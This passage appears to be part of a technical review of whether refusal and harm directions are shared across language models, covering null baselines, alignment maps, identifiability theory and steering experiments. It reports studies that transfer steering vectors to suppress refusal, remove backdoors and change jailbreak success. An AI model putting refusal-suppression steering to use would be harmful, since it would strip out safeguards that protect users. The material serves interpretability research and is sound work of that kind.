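Shuffling the labels separately for each model makes the two directions unrelated. Each is the difference between the means of two random groups, which is a random vector with the activations' covariance. This null therefore adds little to the previous one.

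With the same shuffle in both models, the directions are related even though the labels mean nothing, because both models process the same two groups of prompts. Write ℓ for the list of shuffled labels, +1 or −1 for each prompt, and X and Y for the two centered activation matrices. The directions are proportional to Xᵀℓ and Yᵀℓ. After the best rotation, their dot product averages the sum of the singular values of XᵀY over all shuffles, and their typical lengths are ‖X‖ and ‖Y‖. So

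average aligned cosine ≈ Procrustes similarity

By the same reasoning, the average projection correlation is approximately the linear CKA, because the projections are proportional to Kℓ and Lℓ, where K and L are the two models' Gram matrices. These whole-space scores provide little evidence about whether two models share a harm direction, but they give the level of match that an arbitrary split of the prompts would reach. If the Procrustes similarity is 0.7, an aligned cosine of 0.7 for harm is no higher than meaningless labels would give.

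Directions computed from shuffled labels can also stay close to the real one. In *SteerCheck*, Luo, Liang and Xuan (2026) measured this in Qwen3-14B for a steering vector meant to reduce sycophancy, the habit of agreeing with users who are wrong. They built the vector from 128 pairs of examples, then made 320 null vectors by randomly swapping the labels within each pair. The null vectors' cosines with the real vector averaged near 0, but their standard deviation was 0.58 and a quarter exceeded 0.5. The standard deviation was 0.014 for isotropic vectors and 0.34 for random vectors within the top eight principal components.

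Adding more pairs does not solve this. If dᵢ is the difference in activation within pair i and u is the real direction, the standard deviation of the cosines is approximately

A = (root mean square of dᵢ·u) / (root mean square of ‖dᵢ‖)

The number of pairs cancels out of the formula. A is large when the individual differences lie mostly along one line. Adding them with random signs then gives a vector near that line, in either direction. Luo and colleagues used this formula to predict a value of 0.61, and the measured value was 0.58. Across 21 combinations of model, behaviour and layer, the standard deviation in simulated shuffles was at least 0.44.

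Luo and colleagues stress that the test remains valid when shuffled directions overlap with the real one, provided the labels within each pair are exchangeable, but the overlap limits what the test can distinguish. The problem is worse in comparisons between models. If every pair gave exactly the same difference within each model, each shuffled direction would be the real direction or its reverse. With the same swaps in both models, the null cosine would always equal the real cosine, and even a perfectly shared direction would fail the test. Researchers who use this null should therefore publish A and the cosines between the null directions and the real one, as Luo and colleagues recommend.

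### Unrelated concepts

Ordinary concepts are the most informative comparison, and they match closely. In *Displacement Geometry Captures Platonic Shared Reality Across Models and Modalities*, Shang, Tang and colleagues (2026) compared differences between everyday concepts, such as "dog" minus "cat", in 44 vision and language models. They reduced each model to the same number of principal components, rescaled these to equal variance, and fitted one rotation per pair of models on separate data. The mean cosine between matching differences was 0.91 for pairs of language models, 0.73 for pairs of vision models, and 0.49 between a language model and a vision model. Differences between individual image captions had a mean cosine of 0.73 across language models. If a harm direction reached 0.80 between language models under the same procedure, it would match less closely than the average difference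 between everyday concepts.

*From Stories to Features* (2026) found similar agreement without any map between models. The study computed vectors for 1,036 concepts in three language models. It listed each concept's cosine similarities with the other 1,035 concepts in one model, then correlated that list with the corresponding list from another model. The median rank correlation was 0.987, and nine-tenths of concepts were above 0.967. A harm vector with a correlation of 0.95 would therefore rank in the bottom tenth, even though it would look almost perfectly preserved.

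One null compares harm in model A with other concepts in model B, such as sentiment and politeness. If harm matches harm better than it matches any of these, the agreement is specific to harm, which any claim of a shared harm direction requires. *Do Emotion Concepts Generalize Across Sources, Modalities, and Architectures in Vision-Language Models?* (2026) uses a version of this test on six emotions. It fits a rotation on five of them, measures the cosine for the sixth, and compares the average cosine with results from shuffled emotion names, refitting the rotation for each shuffle.

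Alternatively, one can measure how closely the sentiment directions in A and B match, do the same for politeness and other concepts, and see where harm ranks. If the harm directions match no more closely than most of the others, they may still be shared, but the result would not be specific to safety.

### Untrained networks and base models

Shang and colleagues found that the cosines between matching differences were near zero for randomly initialised networks, so the agreement comes from training rather than architecture. Few studies run this check fully. For example, *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) includes untrained baselines for all three of its alignment measures on only one pair of models.

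An untrained transformer's activations still depend on the words in the prompt, so two untrained networks might show a high projection correlation if the harmful prompts contain different words from the harmless ones. This null is therefore useful for detecting superficial cues, even though trained networks will usually show a higher correlation.

Comparing models with and without safety training can help show whether a match comes from that training or from pretraining. If chat models share a harm direction much more closely than base models do, safety training probably contributed. If base models match just as well, the direction may still be shared, but it reflects what the models learned about harmful text in pretraining, so calling it a refusal direction would be misleading.

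The second outcome is quite plausible. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) had language models play several hundred roles and extracted the main components along which the roles differed. In Gemma 2 27B, the chat model and the base model had nearly identical components when they processed the same text. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) reports that the roles' positions on the first component had correlations above 0.92 across three chat models from different developers. So even though this component is closely tied to how an assistant behaves, the high match across models could have come largely from pretraining.

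### How many controls are enough

Testing a direction against K random ones works like the permutation test in the previous section, so the smallest possible p-value is 1/(K + 1). With one random control, the p-value cannot fall below 0.5, however far the real direction outperforms the control. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 19 controls, and reaching 0.01 takes at least 99.

*Exact testing with random permutations* (2014) proves the formula for that test's p-value. The formula adds 1 to each count, but many programs leave this out. As a result, *Permutation p-values should never be zero* (2016) found, most published permutation p-values are too small by about 1/K. If none of 19 controls scores as high as the real direction, these programs would report a p-value of 0 rather than 0.05.

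Testing several behaviours or null models requires more controls. With ten behaviours, a Bonferroni correction divides the 0.05 threshold by ten, so each behaviour needs 199 controls. Luo and colleagues began with 100 vectors for each of their three null models, but found that the smallest corrected p-value they could get was 3/101, which is above their threshold of 0.01. They needed at least 299 vectors per null model and used 320.

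Random vectors take almost no effort to generate, so there is rarely a good reason to use only one when scoring cosines. Concepts take more work because each needs its own prompts, but *From Stories to Features* already has enough concepts for a p-value below 0.001.

### Kim and Han's ten behaviours

*Cross-Family Universality of Behavioral Axes via Anchor-Projected Representations* (Kim and Han, 2026) makes one of the most direct claims that behavioural directions are shared across model families. Kim and Han compared ten behaviours in five chat models: Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B, Phi-4 and Gemma-2-9B.

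They avoid a fitted map by using the same 300 anchor prompts for every model, taken from 15 existing benchmarks. For each model they record the anchors' activations at one layer, subtract the average and scale each activation to length one. They describe a direction by its dot products with these activations, a list of 300 numbers, so directions from two models can be compared by the cosine between their lists. Since each number is an anchor's projection onto the direction, this cosine is close to the projection correlation computed over the 300 anchors.

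Kim and Han estimated each direction from 100 positive and 100 negative prompts. The mean cosine was 0.79 across the six pairings of Llama, Qwen, Mistral and Phi, but only 0.19 between Gemma and those four. Averaging their published cosines by behaviour gives:

| Behaviour | Positive and negative prompts | Mean cosine, four families | Mean cosine with Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Different benchmarks | 0.94 | 0.63 |
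| Refusal | Same benchmark | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| Toxicity | Different benchmarks | 0.90 | 0.23 |
| Emotion (anger or joy) | Same benchmark | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Sycophancy | Same benchmark | 0.85 | 0.12 |
| Factual questions | Different benchmarks | 0.83 | −0.12 |
| Sentiment | Same benchmark | 0.76 | 0.11 |
| Racial bias | Same benchmark | 0.68 | 0.20 |
| Gender bias | Same benchmark | 0.65 | 0.31 |
| Scientific reasoning | Different benchmarks | 0.57 | −0.08 |

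The appendices give these cosines for every pair of models but no null model for any of them. The results are very probably higher than random vectors would give. If the anchors had 25 effective dimensions in each model and a CKA of 0.8 between models, the cosine between two isotropic directions would have a standard deviation of about 0.18, and 0.79 is more than four times that. Gemma's results also show that the method doesn't produce a high cosine for every pair of models.

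Refusal does less well against stronger null models, which compare it with other behaviours. Among the ten behaviours, it ranks second for agreement across the four model families, behind the contrast between mathematical and other questions. Treating the other nine as controls gives a p-value of 2/10, so there is no evidence that refusal directions match more closely across these families than directions for other behaviours do. Kim and Han also plot the directions in two dimensions, and each behaviour's directions from the four families mostly cluster together. This suggests that refusal directions match each other better than they match directions for other behaviours, but the plot is not a test, and they could easily have reported the cosines between different behaviours.

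The choice of anchors may raise the refusal cosines, because 80 of the 300 come from safety benchmarks. If each model's refusal direction separated those 80 from the rest by four standard deviations, and the models agreed on nothing else, the cosine would still be about 0.76. Recomputing the cosine on the safety anchors alone would show whether the models also agree on finer distinctions among them.

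Kim and Han chose each model's layer from seven depths to maximise the cosine between different families' directions for the same behaviour. They then report that same cosine, 0.79, so it is somewhat inflated. The inflation is probably modest, because the cosines were stable over a broad range of middle layers, and detection was equally good when every model used the same relative depth. Choosing the layers on five behaviours and reporting the other five would remove the doubt.

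The detection results are strong for four of the five model families. Kim and Han trained classifiers on the anchor coordinates of four models and tested them on the fifth. When the fifth was Llama, Qwen, Mistral or Phi, the classifiers identified which of the ten behaviours a prompt belonged to with 83% accuracy and separated positive from negative prompts with a mean AUROC of 0.95. When it was Gemma, accuracy was 16% (chance is 10%) and the mean AUROC was 0.74. Performance hardly fell with 75 anchors instead of 300.

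However, good detection does not require closely matching directions. Classifiers trained only on Gemma reached an AUROC of 0.92 on Mistral, although the average cosine between Gemma's and Mistral's directions was only 0.20. Classifiers trained only on Llama reached 0.94. The ten-way test is also hard to interpret because the prompts for most behaviours come from different benchmarks, so a classifier could succeed by identifying the benchmark. A text-only classifier would be a good baseline.

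For steering, Kim and Han averaged the directions from the other four models, converted the average into Mistral's activation space using only the anchors, and added it with a strength from −5 to +5. They measured refusal as the share of answers that a safety classifier judged safe:

| Change in refusal rate from −5 to +5 | Transported | Native | Random |
|---|---|---|---|
| WildJailbreak | +0.22 | +0.31 | +0.03 |
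| JailbreakBench | +0.43 | +0.44 | +0.07 |
| XSTest | +0.46 | +0.55 | +0.02 |

The transported direction did nearly as well as the native one on JailbreakBench, and far better than the random control on all three benchmarks. But the control was a single random vector, and comparison with one vector cannot give a p-value below 0.5. It is also a control for steering, so it does not provide a chance level for the cosines used to support the claim of a shared geometry.

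### When the datasets create the match

Four of Kim and Han's contrasts take their positive and negative prompts from different benchmarks. The toxicity direction, for example, is the difference between online comments and news stories. Any model that distinguishes the two styles will yield such a direction, whether or not it represents toxicity. But style alone does not seem to explain the high average, because the mean cosine across the four families is 0.81 for these four contrasts and 0.78 for the six that don't mix benchmarks. For refusal, both kinds of prompt come from WildJailbreak, which reduces the problem, but its harmful and harmless prompts may still differ in wording.

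A small difference of this kind can produce a nearly perfect match. Chang and colleagues computed a harm direction by taking the usual difference in means at the last token of the instruction. In 21 of their 25 data recipes, projections onto this direction correlated at about 0.99 between pretraining runs. But 84% of the harmful instructions ended in a word, compared with 19% of the harmless ones. In 71 of 75 runs, which token came last explained at least 97% of the variation in the projections. After they subtracted the average projection for each last token, the correlation in those 21 recipes fell to 0.74. The refusal direction, which they read after the instruction, had a correlation of 0.73 to 0.80 after the same correction.

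Probes can also mistake harmless prompts for harmful ones. *False Sense of Security* (2025) replaced the harmful content of prompts while preserving their grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The accuracy of harm probes fell by 60 to 90 percentage points, to as low as 8%, because they still classified the harmless versions as harmful. Two models could share this mistake and still have closely matching "harm" directions.

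Surface-matched pairs are the best remedy. For each harmful prompt, a researcher writes a harmless one with the same structure, length, punctuation and final words, then averages the within-pair differences in activation. This cancels anything the two prompts share, including the style of the dataset. If a classifier given only the text can still separate the harmful prompts from the harmless ones well in new pairs, some surface cue remains.

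Son and colleagues did something similar with their matched sets of four prompts, subtracting answerable controls from the refusals. The subtraction is a better reason to reject shared templates as the explanation for their result than the one they give, which is that the controls resembled each other more than the refusals did. A strong template effect could also produce that pattern. Checking topics is easier but gives weaker evidence. Joad and colleagues labelled the subject of every prompt in their 11 refusal categories and found that no subject made up more than 12% of the total, and that politics and law appeared in all 11. This makes it unlikely that each direction represents a single topic, but the directions could still reflect differences in style between the refused prompts and the harmless ones.

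Even matched pairs differ in some words, such as "bomb" and "bread". A good set also varies alarming words independently of harm, as it should for CKA, so that the remaining word differences change from pair to pair and tend to average out.

Matching the pairs more closely on surface features also makes the label-swapping null less useful. As irrelevant differences disappear, the differences within pairs lie closer to a single line, A rises towards 1, and the swapped directions stay close to the real direction or its reverse. Directions for other concepts are then a better comparison, provided that they also come from surface-matched pairs. Otherwise, another concept's direction could outrank a surface-matched harm direction only because its pairs also differ in style.

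## Does an alignment map find a shared direction or create one?

An aligned cosine depends on the map used to align the models. For example, Shang and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.91 for everyday concepts after fitting a rotation to each pair of language models. If a map is flexible enough, or if researchers fit it on the wrong prompts, it can align two unrelated harm directions and produce a cosine that looks the same as one from a real correspondence.

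### From copying to many-layer maps

The simplest option is to copy the direction without fitting a map. Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*. They took a refusal direction from LLaDA-8B-Instruct, which writes by filling in masked tokens over many passes, and applied it to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which writes from left to right. The direction did not transfer reliably, and they concluded that safety representations depend on architecture. The test can't support that conclusion, because raw coordinates don't carry over between separately trained models, whatever their architecture.

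To fit a map, researchers run n prompts through both models. Let xᵢ and yᵢ be the source and target activations on prompt i, after subtracting each model's average. The two standard linear maps both start from the matrix

M = y₁x₁ᵀ + y₂x₂ᵀ + … + yₙxₙᵀ

Procrustes decomposes the matrix M = Σyᵢxᵢᵀ as USVᵀ and uses the orthogonal matrix Q = UVᵀ. Of all rotations and reflections, Q gives the largest total dot product between the mapped activations Qxᵢ and the target activations yᵢ. Ridge regression minimises the squared prediction error plus λ times the sum of the squared entries of W, which gives W = M(G + λI)⁻¹, where G = Σxᵢxᵢᵀ. Unlike Q, W can stretch some directions and shrink others.

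Whether two directions count as the same depends on the type of map used to align them. The harm directions of models C and D from the first section had a cosine of 0.47 after the best rotation, but they match perfectly under a linear map that can stretch axes. Both results are correct, because the rotation tests whether both models represent each property with the same relative strength, while the linear map tests only whether the same information is linearly available in both.

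If the linear map W predicts the target's activations perfectly, it maps the source's difference in means exactly onto the target's, no matter how we label the prompts. So a close match under a very accurate linear map follows from the general fit and is not evidence of anything specific to harm.

A linear map W also transforms mean differences and probes differently. A mean difference v becomes Wv, but a probe's weights must be multiplied by the inverse transpose of W to keep its scores the same. The two rules agree when W is a rotation. The map from C to D, however, multiplies the first coordinate by 4 and divides the second by 4. It turns (1, 4) into (4, 1) as a mean difference and into (0.25, 16) as a set of probe weights, which are 75° apart.

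Some researchers map activations with small neural networks or autoencoders, which convert the source activation into an intermediate code and decode it into the target's space. A direction has no single counterpart under a nonlinear map, because the same step in the source can produce different steps in the target depending on where it starts. Many-layer maps build each target layer's activation from several source layers.

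### Fewer prompts than dimensions

A linear map from a model of width 4,096 to one of width 5,120 has about 21 million adjustable parameters. With 1,000 prompts and no regularization, some map W will normally reproduce every target activation exactly, even if the target's activations are replaced with random numbers. If the researcher then computes both harm directions from the same 1,000 prompts, their cosine after alignment is 1. A rotation has less freedom, but it can come close when dimensions far outnumber prompts, for the same reason that Procrustes similarity is inflated.

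Too few prompts can also hide a direction that the models share. After centering, 1,000 prompts span at most 999 dimensions of the source model's activation space. Ridge regression maps any part of a direction that lies outside those dimensions to zero, and Procrustes maps it to an arbitrary direction.

Testing the map on new prompts reveals this kind of overfitting, because a map that has fitted noise predicts poorly on them. The more serious problem would go undetected even with unlimited prompts.

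### Fitting on the contrast aligns the directions

A rotation or reflection can map any unit vector onto any other. For example, if u and v are two different unit vectors and w is u − v scaled to length one, the reflection x − 2(w·x)w swaps u and v and leaves every vector perpendicular to both unchanged. Finding a map of this kind that matches two models' harm directions is therefore no evidence that the models share a direction. Any evidence has to come from requiring the same map to fit other things too.

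Suppose half of the n fitting prompts are harmful and half harmless. Let a be the source model's mean difference and b the target's. The source activation on a harmful prompt is a/2 plus a remainder εᵢ, and on a harmless prompt it is −a/2 plus a remainder. The target activations are ±b/2 plus a remainder ηᵢ. The remainders average to zero within each class, so the cross terms cancel and

M = (n/4) baᵀ + Σ ηᵢεᵢᵀ

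The total dot product that Procrustes maximises is then

(n/4) b·Qa + Σ ηᵢ·Qεᵢ

The first term is the aligned cosine multiplied by n|a||b|/4, so Procrustes partly maximises the number that the researcher will later present as evidence. If the models have nothing in common within each class, the second term is only noise, and with enough prompts the fitted rotation maps a almost exactly onto b.

The effect is strong even when the rest of the data opposes it. Suppose both models encode formality on the first coordinate and length on the second, in exactly the same way and with a variance of 1 each, so the correct map is no rotation. Model A adds harm along the first coordinate, with a = (4, 0), and model B along the second, with b = (0, 4). The true cosine is 0. With balanced classes,

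M/n = [[1, 0], [4, 1]]

The 1s come from formality and length, and the 4 comes from the harm contrast. The best rotation turns A by 63°, since tan 63° ≈ 4/2, and the cosine between the two harm directions becomes 0.89. Least-squares regression, which is less constrained than a rotation, gives a cosine of 0.97.

This false map, the 63° rotation, does well on held-out prompts from the same two classes. Its average squared error is 3.1, compared with 8 for the correct map and 6 for predicting the average activation. The contrast between the classes is a real and repeatable feature of the data, so the map has not overfitted in the usual sense. It captures which group in one model goes with which group in the other, and the researcher supplied that information by choosing the prompts.

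Harmless prompts would reveal the error in this two-dimensional example, because the rotated map does worse on them than predicting the average. But if the models had 4,096 coordinates and agreed on the other 4,094, the best rotation would still turn only the plane containing the two harm directions. The squared error on harmless prompts would then be about 0.05% of the total variation, which is too small to notice in an overall score.

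The cosine falls quickly as the contrast makes up less of the fitting data. These are the values for the same two models when the remaining prompts lack the contrast and centre on the same average:

| Share of fitting prompts from the harm contrast | Cosine after rotation | Cosine after least squares |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.89 | 0.97 |
| 50% | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| 10% | 0.20 | 0.37 |
| 1% | 0.02 | 0.04 |

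The true cosine is 0 in every row. A few harmful requests in a large general dataset therefore add little false similarity, but a map fitted on a refusal dataset can produce nearly the whole match.

### Leaving the contrast out

The remedy is to fit the map on prompts that do not contain the contrast between harmful and harmless, transport the direction, and then test it on harmful and harmless prompts. The layers should also be chosen without using this contrast, because picking the pair with the highest harm cosine reintroduces it.

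A success under these conditions is much stronger evidence than a failure. If the fitting prompts hardly vary along the harm direction, they barely constrain where the map sends it. Researchers can check for this by comparing the prompts' variance along that direction in the source model with their variance along other directions. Ridge regression shrinks directions with little variance in the fitting data, so a short transported vector is another warning sign. Many studies rescale the transported vector to a standard length, which removes this sign, so they should also report its original length.

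If a study has already fitted its map on the contrast between harmful and harmless prompts, the researcher can check how much that mattered by shuffling the target's prompts within each class and refitting the map. This destroys any correspondence between individual prompts but keeps the term (n/4)baᵀ. If the cosine stays high, the class labels are enough to produce it. The models may still share the direction, but this experiment can't show whether they do. Shuffling all the prompts together would also remove the contrast, giving a misleadingly low baseline.

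### Published transfers

Oozeer, Nathawani and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Space Interventions Can Be Transferred Between Large Language Models*, used learned maps to move steering vectors across the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They report that the vectors predictably changed the receiving model's outputs in two tasks, refusing harmful prompts and removing backdoors (hidden triggers that switch on unwanted behaviour). In a third task, they trained models to tie useful knowledge to a backdoor and tested whether an intervention could separate the two. They also found that smaller models could help align larger ones, and that autoencoder maps between a base model and its fine-tuned version could switch the model between base and fine-tuned behaviour.

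These results show that a learned map can transfer a useful intervention between models, which may be enough for an engineer. They are weaker evidence that the models already shared the direction, unless the maps were fitted without examples of the behaviour. The switch between base and fine-tuned models adds little evidence of this because a fine-tuned model inherits its base model's coordinates.

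In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps*, Sudakov, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026) trained maps for all 42 ordered pairs of seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma chat models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. They trained the maps on about 1,000 general instructions from the LIMA dataset, and used separate refusal prompts to build the refusal direction and to choose the steering layer and strength.

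The alignment map, MATCHA, computes a new set of weights over all the source layers for each target layer and each prompt. It mixes the source layers using these weights, then sends the result through a projection and a small network that all layers share. The number of prompts was smaller than any model's width, although each prompt supplied an activation from every layer.

The map did generalise to new prompts. Sudakov and colleagues checked, for 300 test prompts, whether the target activation nearest to each mapped activation came from the same prompt. It did for 81% to 85% of prompts on average, depending on the models' relative sizes. The best map that paired layers one to one reached 69% to 76%, and linear regression between layers at matching depths reached 54% to 63%. Performance fell when they allowed each target layer only one source layer. Pairs involving Gemma aligned worst, in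 line with Gemma's low cosines in Kim and Han's study.

Transferred tools worked less well than these retrieval scores might suggest. A probe that predicts whether a model's answer to a trivia question is wrong reached an average AUROC of only 0.66 to 0.69 on activations mapped from another model, though this may be partly because the probe itself is weak. The best one-to-one maps reached about 0.65 to 0.66.

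Sudakov and colleagues mapped a model's activations into the space of the model that supplied the refusal direction, steered them there, and mapped the change back. On three sets of harmful requests, this suppressed refusal more than the other maps did. They compared it with no steering and with native steering, but a random direction sent through the same maps would have been a better test of whether the effect was specific to the refusal direction.

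The steering strengths they chose are a reason for caution. For each pair, they tried positive and negative strengths and kept the one that produced the most compliance on validation prompts. In six of the 42 pairs, the chosen strength pushed towards refusal. All six pairs included one of the two smallest Qwen models. Either the maps reversed the direction in these cases or a large push disrupted the model, and neither is evidence of a shared refusal direction. Because MATCHA's weights vary with the prompt, its success would show that an intervention transfers, but not that one fixed direction does.

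The cleanest fit is in *Do Models Share Safety Representations?*, in which Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues (2026) transferred a safety direction from language models to image and video generators. They computed the direction from 1,000 pairs of prompts that describe nearly the same scene, one safe and one unsafe. They fitted the maps on separate data, training on 80% of 27,000 harmless texts from Wikipedia and image captions. That is more than five texts for each of Llama-3.1-8B's 4,096 dimensions. They then added the transferred direction to the activations of the text encoder, the component that reads the prompt for the generator.

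To measure the effect, they used 4,703 prompts that tend to produce inappropriate images and counted how many images either of two detectors flagged as unsafe. With Llama-3.1-8B as the source, the shares were:

| Direction added | Flux1-Schnell | Flux1-Dev | Qwen-Image | Z-Image-Turbo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.307 | 0.286 | 0.384 | 0.304 |
| Random | 0.281 | 0.299 | 0.222 | 0.171 |
| Native | 0.085 | 0.096 | 0.163 | 0.091 |
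| Transported by rotation | 0.038 | 0.035 | 0.087 | 0.002 |
| Transported by ridge regression | 0.110 | 0.124 | 0.171 | 0.105 |
| Transported by small network | 0.114 | 0.124 | 0.184 | 0.121 |

The ridge results are the most convincing. They were close to the native results on all four generators, and the images were of similar quality. The small network did no better than ridge regression, which suggests that a linear map captures most of what transfers.

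Part of the rotation's apparent advantage over the native direction comes from damaging the images, since a generator that produces poor images will also produce fewer recognisably unsafe ones. On Z-Image-Turbo, FID, which measures how far a set of images departs from a reference set, rose from 31.7 to 73.5 with the rotation and to 42.1 with the native direction. Image damage does not explain the result on Flux1-Schnell, where the rotation left slightly better images than the native direction.

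The random direction had almost no effect on the two Flux models, so the evidence there is strong. On Qwen-Image and Z-Image-Turbo, it achieved 73% and 62% of the native direction's reduction, though with worse images, so much of the drop there may come simply from disturbing the encoder. Poppi and colleagues also tried a direction made by feeding the names of the six unsafe categories to the target's own encoder. This lowered the unsafe share on Flux1-Schnell to 0.149 without a source model.

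Because the maps were fitted without the safety contrast, they could not have created the match in the way described above. The study is therefore good evidence that language models and text encoders represent violent and sexual content in corresponding ways, which is a narrower finding than a shared refusal direction. One of the study's example pairs contrasts a man lying still on a pavement with a bloodied corpse there. This is an ordinary difference in meaning, of the kind that Shang and colleagues found to match closely across models.

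### What theory says about a good linear fit

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) gives a mathematical reason to expect separately trained language models to have linearly related activations, at least in the last layer. The argument applies to models that assign each possible next token y a probability proportional to exp(f(x)·g(y)), where f(x) is the last activation for the text x and g(y) is a vector for the token. Most language models have this form.

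Suppose two such models, f and f′, give exactly the same probabilities for every text. For any two tokens, the ratio of their probabilities is then also the same. Taking logarithms removes the normalising constant and leaves

(g(y₁) − g(y₂))·f(x) = (g′(y₁) − g′(y₂))·f′(x)

For activations with m coordinates, the differences between the vectors in m such pairs of tokens form the columns of two matrices, L and L′, one for each model. Then Lᵀf(x) = L′ᵀf′(x) for every text x. If both matrices are invertible, f(x) = (Lᵀ)⁻¹L′ᵀf′(x), so one fixed linear map converts either model's activations into the other's. This invertibility condition, called diversity, requires more tokens than dimensions, which most modern language models have. The proof also assumes that the two models have equal widths, although Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026) cite an extension to unequal widths in *Statistical and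 structural identifiability in representation learning*.

The theorem guarantees a linear map, but that map need not be a rotation, so two models with identical outputs can fail a test based on Procrustes. The map also carries over every linearly readable property, so under these conditions harm would be shared only in the same sense as every other such property.

Real models never have identical outputs, and nearly identical outputs guarantee much less about their representations. *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* (Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues, 2025) proves this with a model that places clusters of inputs around a circle, one for each label, with each label's vector pointing at its own cluster. A second model has the same clusters in a different order. When the label vectors are long, both models give almost all the probability to the same label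 for each input, but no linear map can put the clusters into the other order.

They measured the difference in outputs by KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The KL divergence fell from 0.89 to 0.0001 as they lengthened the vectors, but the average correlation after the best linear maps, which would be 1 for linearly equivalent models, never exceeded 0.001. Two trained image classifiers that differed only in random seed performed almost equally well, with test losses of 1.19 and 1.18, but had a correlation of just 0.55. The cluster for trucks lay between automobiles and ships in one classifier and between automobiles and horses in the other. Their outputs were not nearly equal, however, since the KL divergence between them was about 1.1. Both classifiers also had only two-dimensional representations, which crowd the clusters together. In separate experiments on artificial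 data, wider networks learned more similar representations.

KL divergence misses these differences because it gives little weight to improbable labels. *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (Nielsen, Marconato et al., 2026) replaces it with the distance between the models' logits, the scores that become probabilities. The paper proves that when this distance is small enough, the last-layer activations are close to linearly related, and a concept that a linear probe can read in one model is nearly as readable in the other. A small KL divergence can guarantee this too, but only if no token's probability is too close to zero. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, the factor that converts KL divergence into squared logit distance is at least 23 million, so the guarantee is useless in practice.

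They also trained student models to imitate a teacher that classified birds and represented attributes such as crest colour. Students trained with KL divergence matched the teacher's accuracy on the classes, but linear probes recovered the attributes only slightly better than the 3% expected by chance. The best result for students trained on logits was 17 percentage points below the teacher. A model can therefore match another model's answers without matching its concepts. However, these representations had only ten dimensions, and a language model's varied outputs may constrain its representations far more.

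All of these results concern the last layer, while researchers usually take refusal directions from the middle of a model. When Roeder and colleagues compared four sizes of GPT-2, an early language model, the last layers were more linearly related than the earlier layers they tested. Nelson and colleagues extend the theory to intermediate layers. They show that if training always leads to the same outputs, an intermediate layer is the same in every run up to a rotation, reflection or shift and an error

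ε = c√(2L + L²) Δ

where c and Δ do not depend on the model, and L measures how much the later layers stretch or compress distances. If they preserve distances exactly, L and the error are both 0. At L = 0.1, the square root is already 0.46. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that the condition on L is difficult to test, and the theorem compares runs of one model on the same data rather than, say, Llama with Qwen.

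A good linear fit on general text is therefore roughly what we should expect from two models that predict text well, so it adds little to the case for a particular shared direction. Theory also gives the least support for a shared harm direction, where safety researchers need it most, because the models' outputs are least alike on the prompts that define that direction. Each developer trains its chat models to respond to harmful requests in its own way, and Chang and colleagues found that even models with the same data and safety training fail on different jailbreaks.

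A useful test is to fit a linear map W without the contrast and then measure its error on that direction, |Wa − b|/|b|, where a and b are the mean differences between harmful and harmless prompts in the source and target models. The error is 0 if the map predicts b exactly and 1 if it does no better than predicting no difference. Repeating the calculation for other concepts shows whether the map predicts the harm difference as well as it predicts ordinary differences in meaning.

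## Does the transported direction control the same behaviour in the other model?

Even when the map between two models is accurate, a transported direction may not control the same behaviour in the target model. To show that it controls refusal, for example, researchers have to change the target model's activations along it and compare the effect with that of other changes of the same size. Two studies from 2026 did this and reached opposite conclusions, one about refusal and the other about emergent misalignment.

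### A readable property may have no effect

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2 2B about 50 invented entities, such as the capital of "Norlandia", and 50 real ones. From layer 5 onwards, a probe separated the two groups with an AUROC of 1.000. The difference-in-means direction also separated them perfectly. Adding this direction should have made the model decline to answer more often, but it made up more answers instead.

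For another behaviour, one direction worked for both detection and steering. Gemma normally puts code markers around JSON data. Galeone and colleagues found a direction that revealed whether it would do so and, when they added it, stopped the markers on every query. None of 100 random directions or ten directions built from irrelevant words had this effect. Good detection therefore did not indicate which direction would work for steering. Neither did the cosine between separately built detection and control directions, which was near chance for both behaviours.

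A probe can also draw on a mixture of features, only some of which affect the model's output. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used a sparse autoencoder to decompose a truth probe for Gemma 2 9B into features, then ablated sets of equal size. Ablating features important to both the probe and the model's output changed the model's true-or-false answer on 13% to 27% of statements. Ablating features important only to the probe changed the answer on 6% of statements, compared with 1% for random features, even though it had the largest effect on the probe's score.

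*Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) restricted probes to directions that strongly affect later computation. Steering with these probes worked much better than with ordinary ones, and median accuracy fell only from 93.8% to 90.4%. Ordinary probes apparently gain their last few points of accuracy from directions that have little effect on later computation.

Bosco and Srinivasan found a similar gap inside Falcon-Mamba. The step size, which sets how strongly each token updates the model's recurrent state, predicted harm with an AUROC of 0.95 even on prompts matched for wording. Replacing it with a constant left the refusal rate about the same (91.7% before, 95.8% after), though they tested only 24 responses. In Codestral-Mamba, a code model that rarely refuses, harm could be detected perfectly, but amplifying the refusal direction never produced refusals in coherent text. A harm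 detector could therefore transfer perfectly to a model that has almost no refusal behaviour to control.

### A change in behaviour may have other causes

The opposite mistake is to credit a direction with a change that almost any direction would have caused. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered the events in generated stories, and a random direction lowered the target outcome by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) found that random perturbations shifted some larger Qwen models towards English, and recommends judging a direction's effect against the model's general sensitivity to perturbation.

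Such effects can be large. Bosco and Srinivasan gave RWKV-6 jailbreak prompts and measured attack success, the share of responses that a judge model rated unsafe. Amplifying the refusal direction lowered attack success from 47.5% to 17.5%, but a random direction of the same size raised it to 82.5%, and 97.5% of the responses with the random direction were still coherent.

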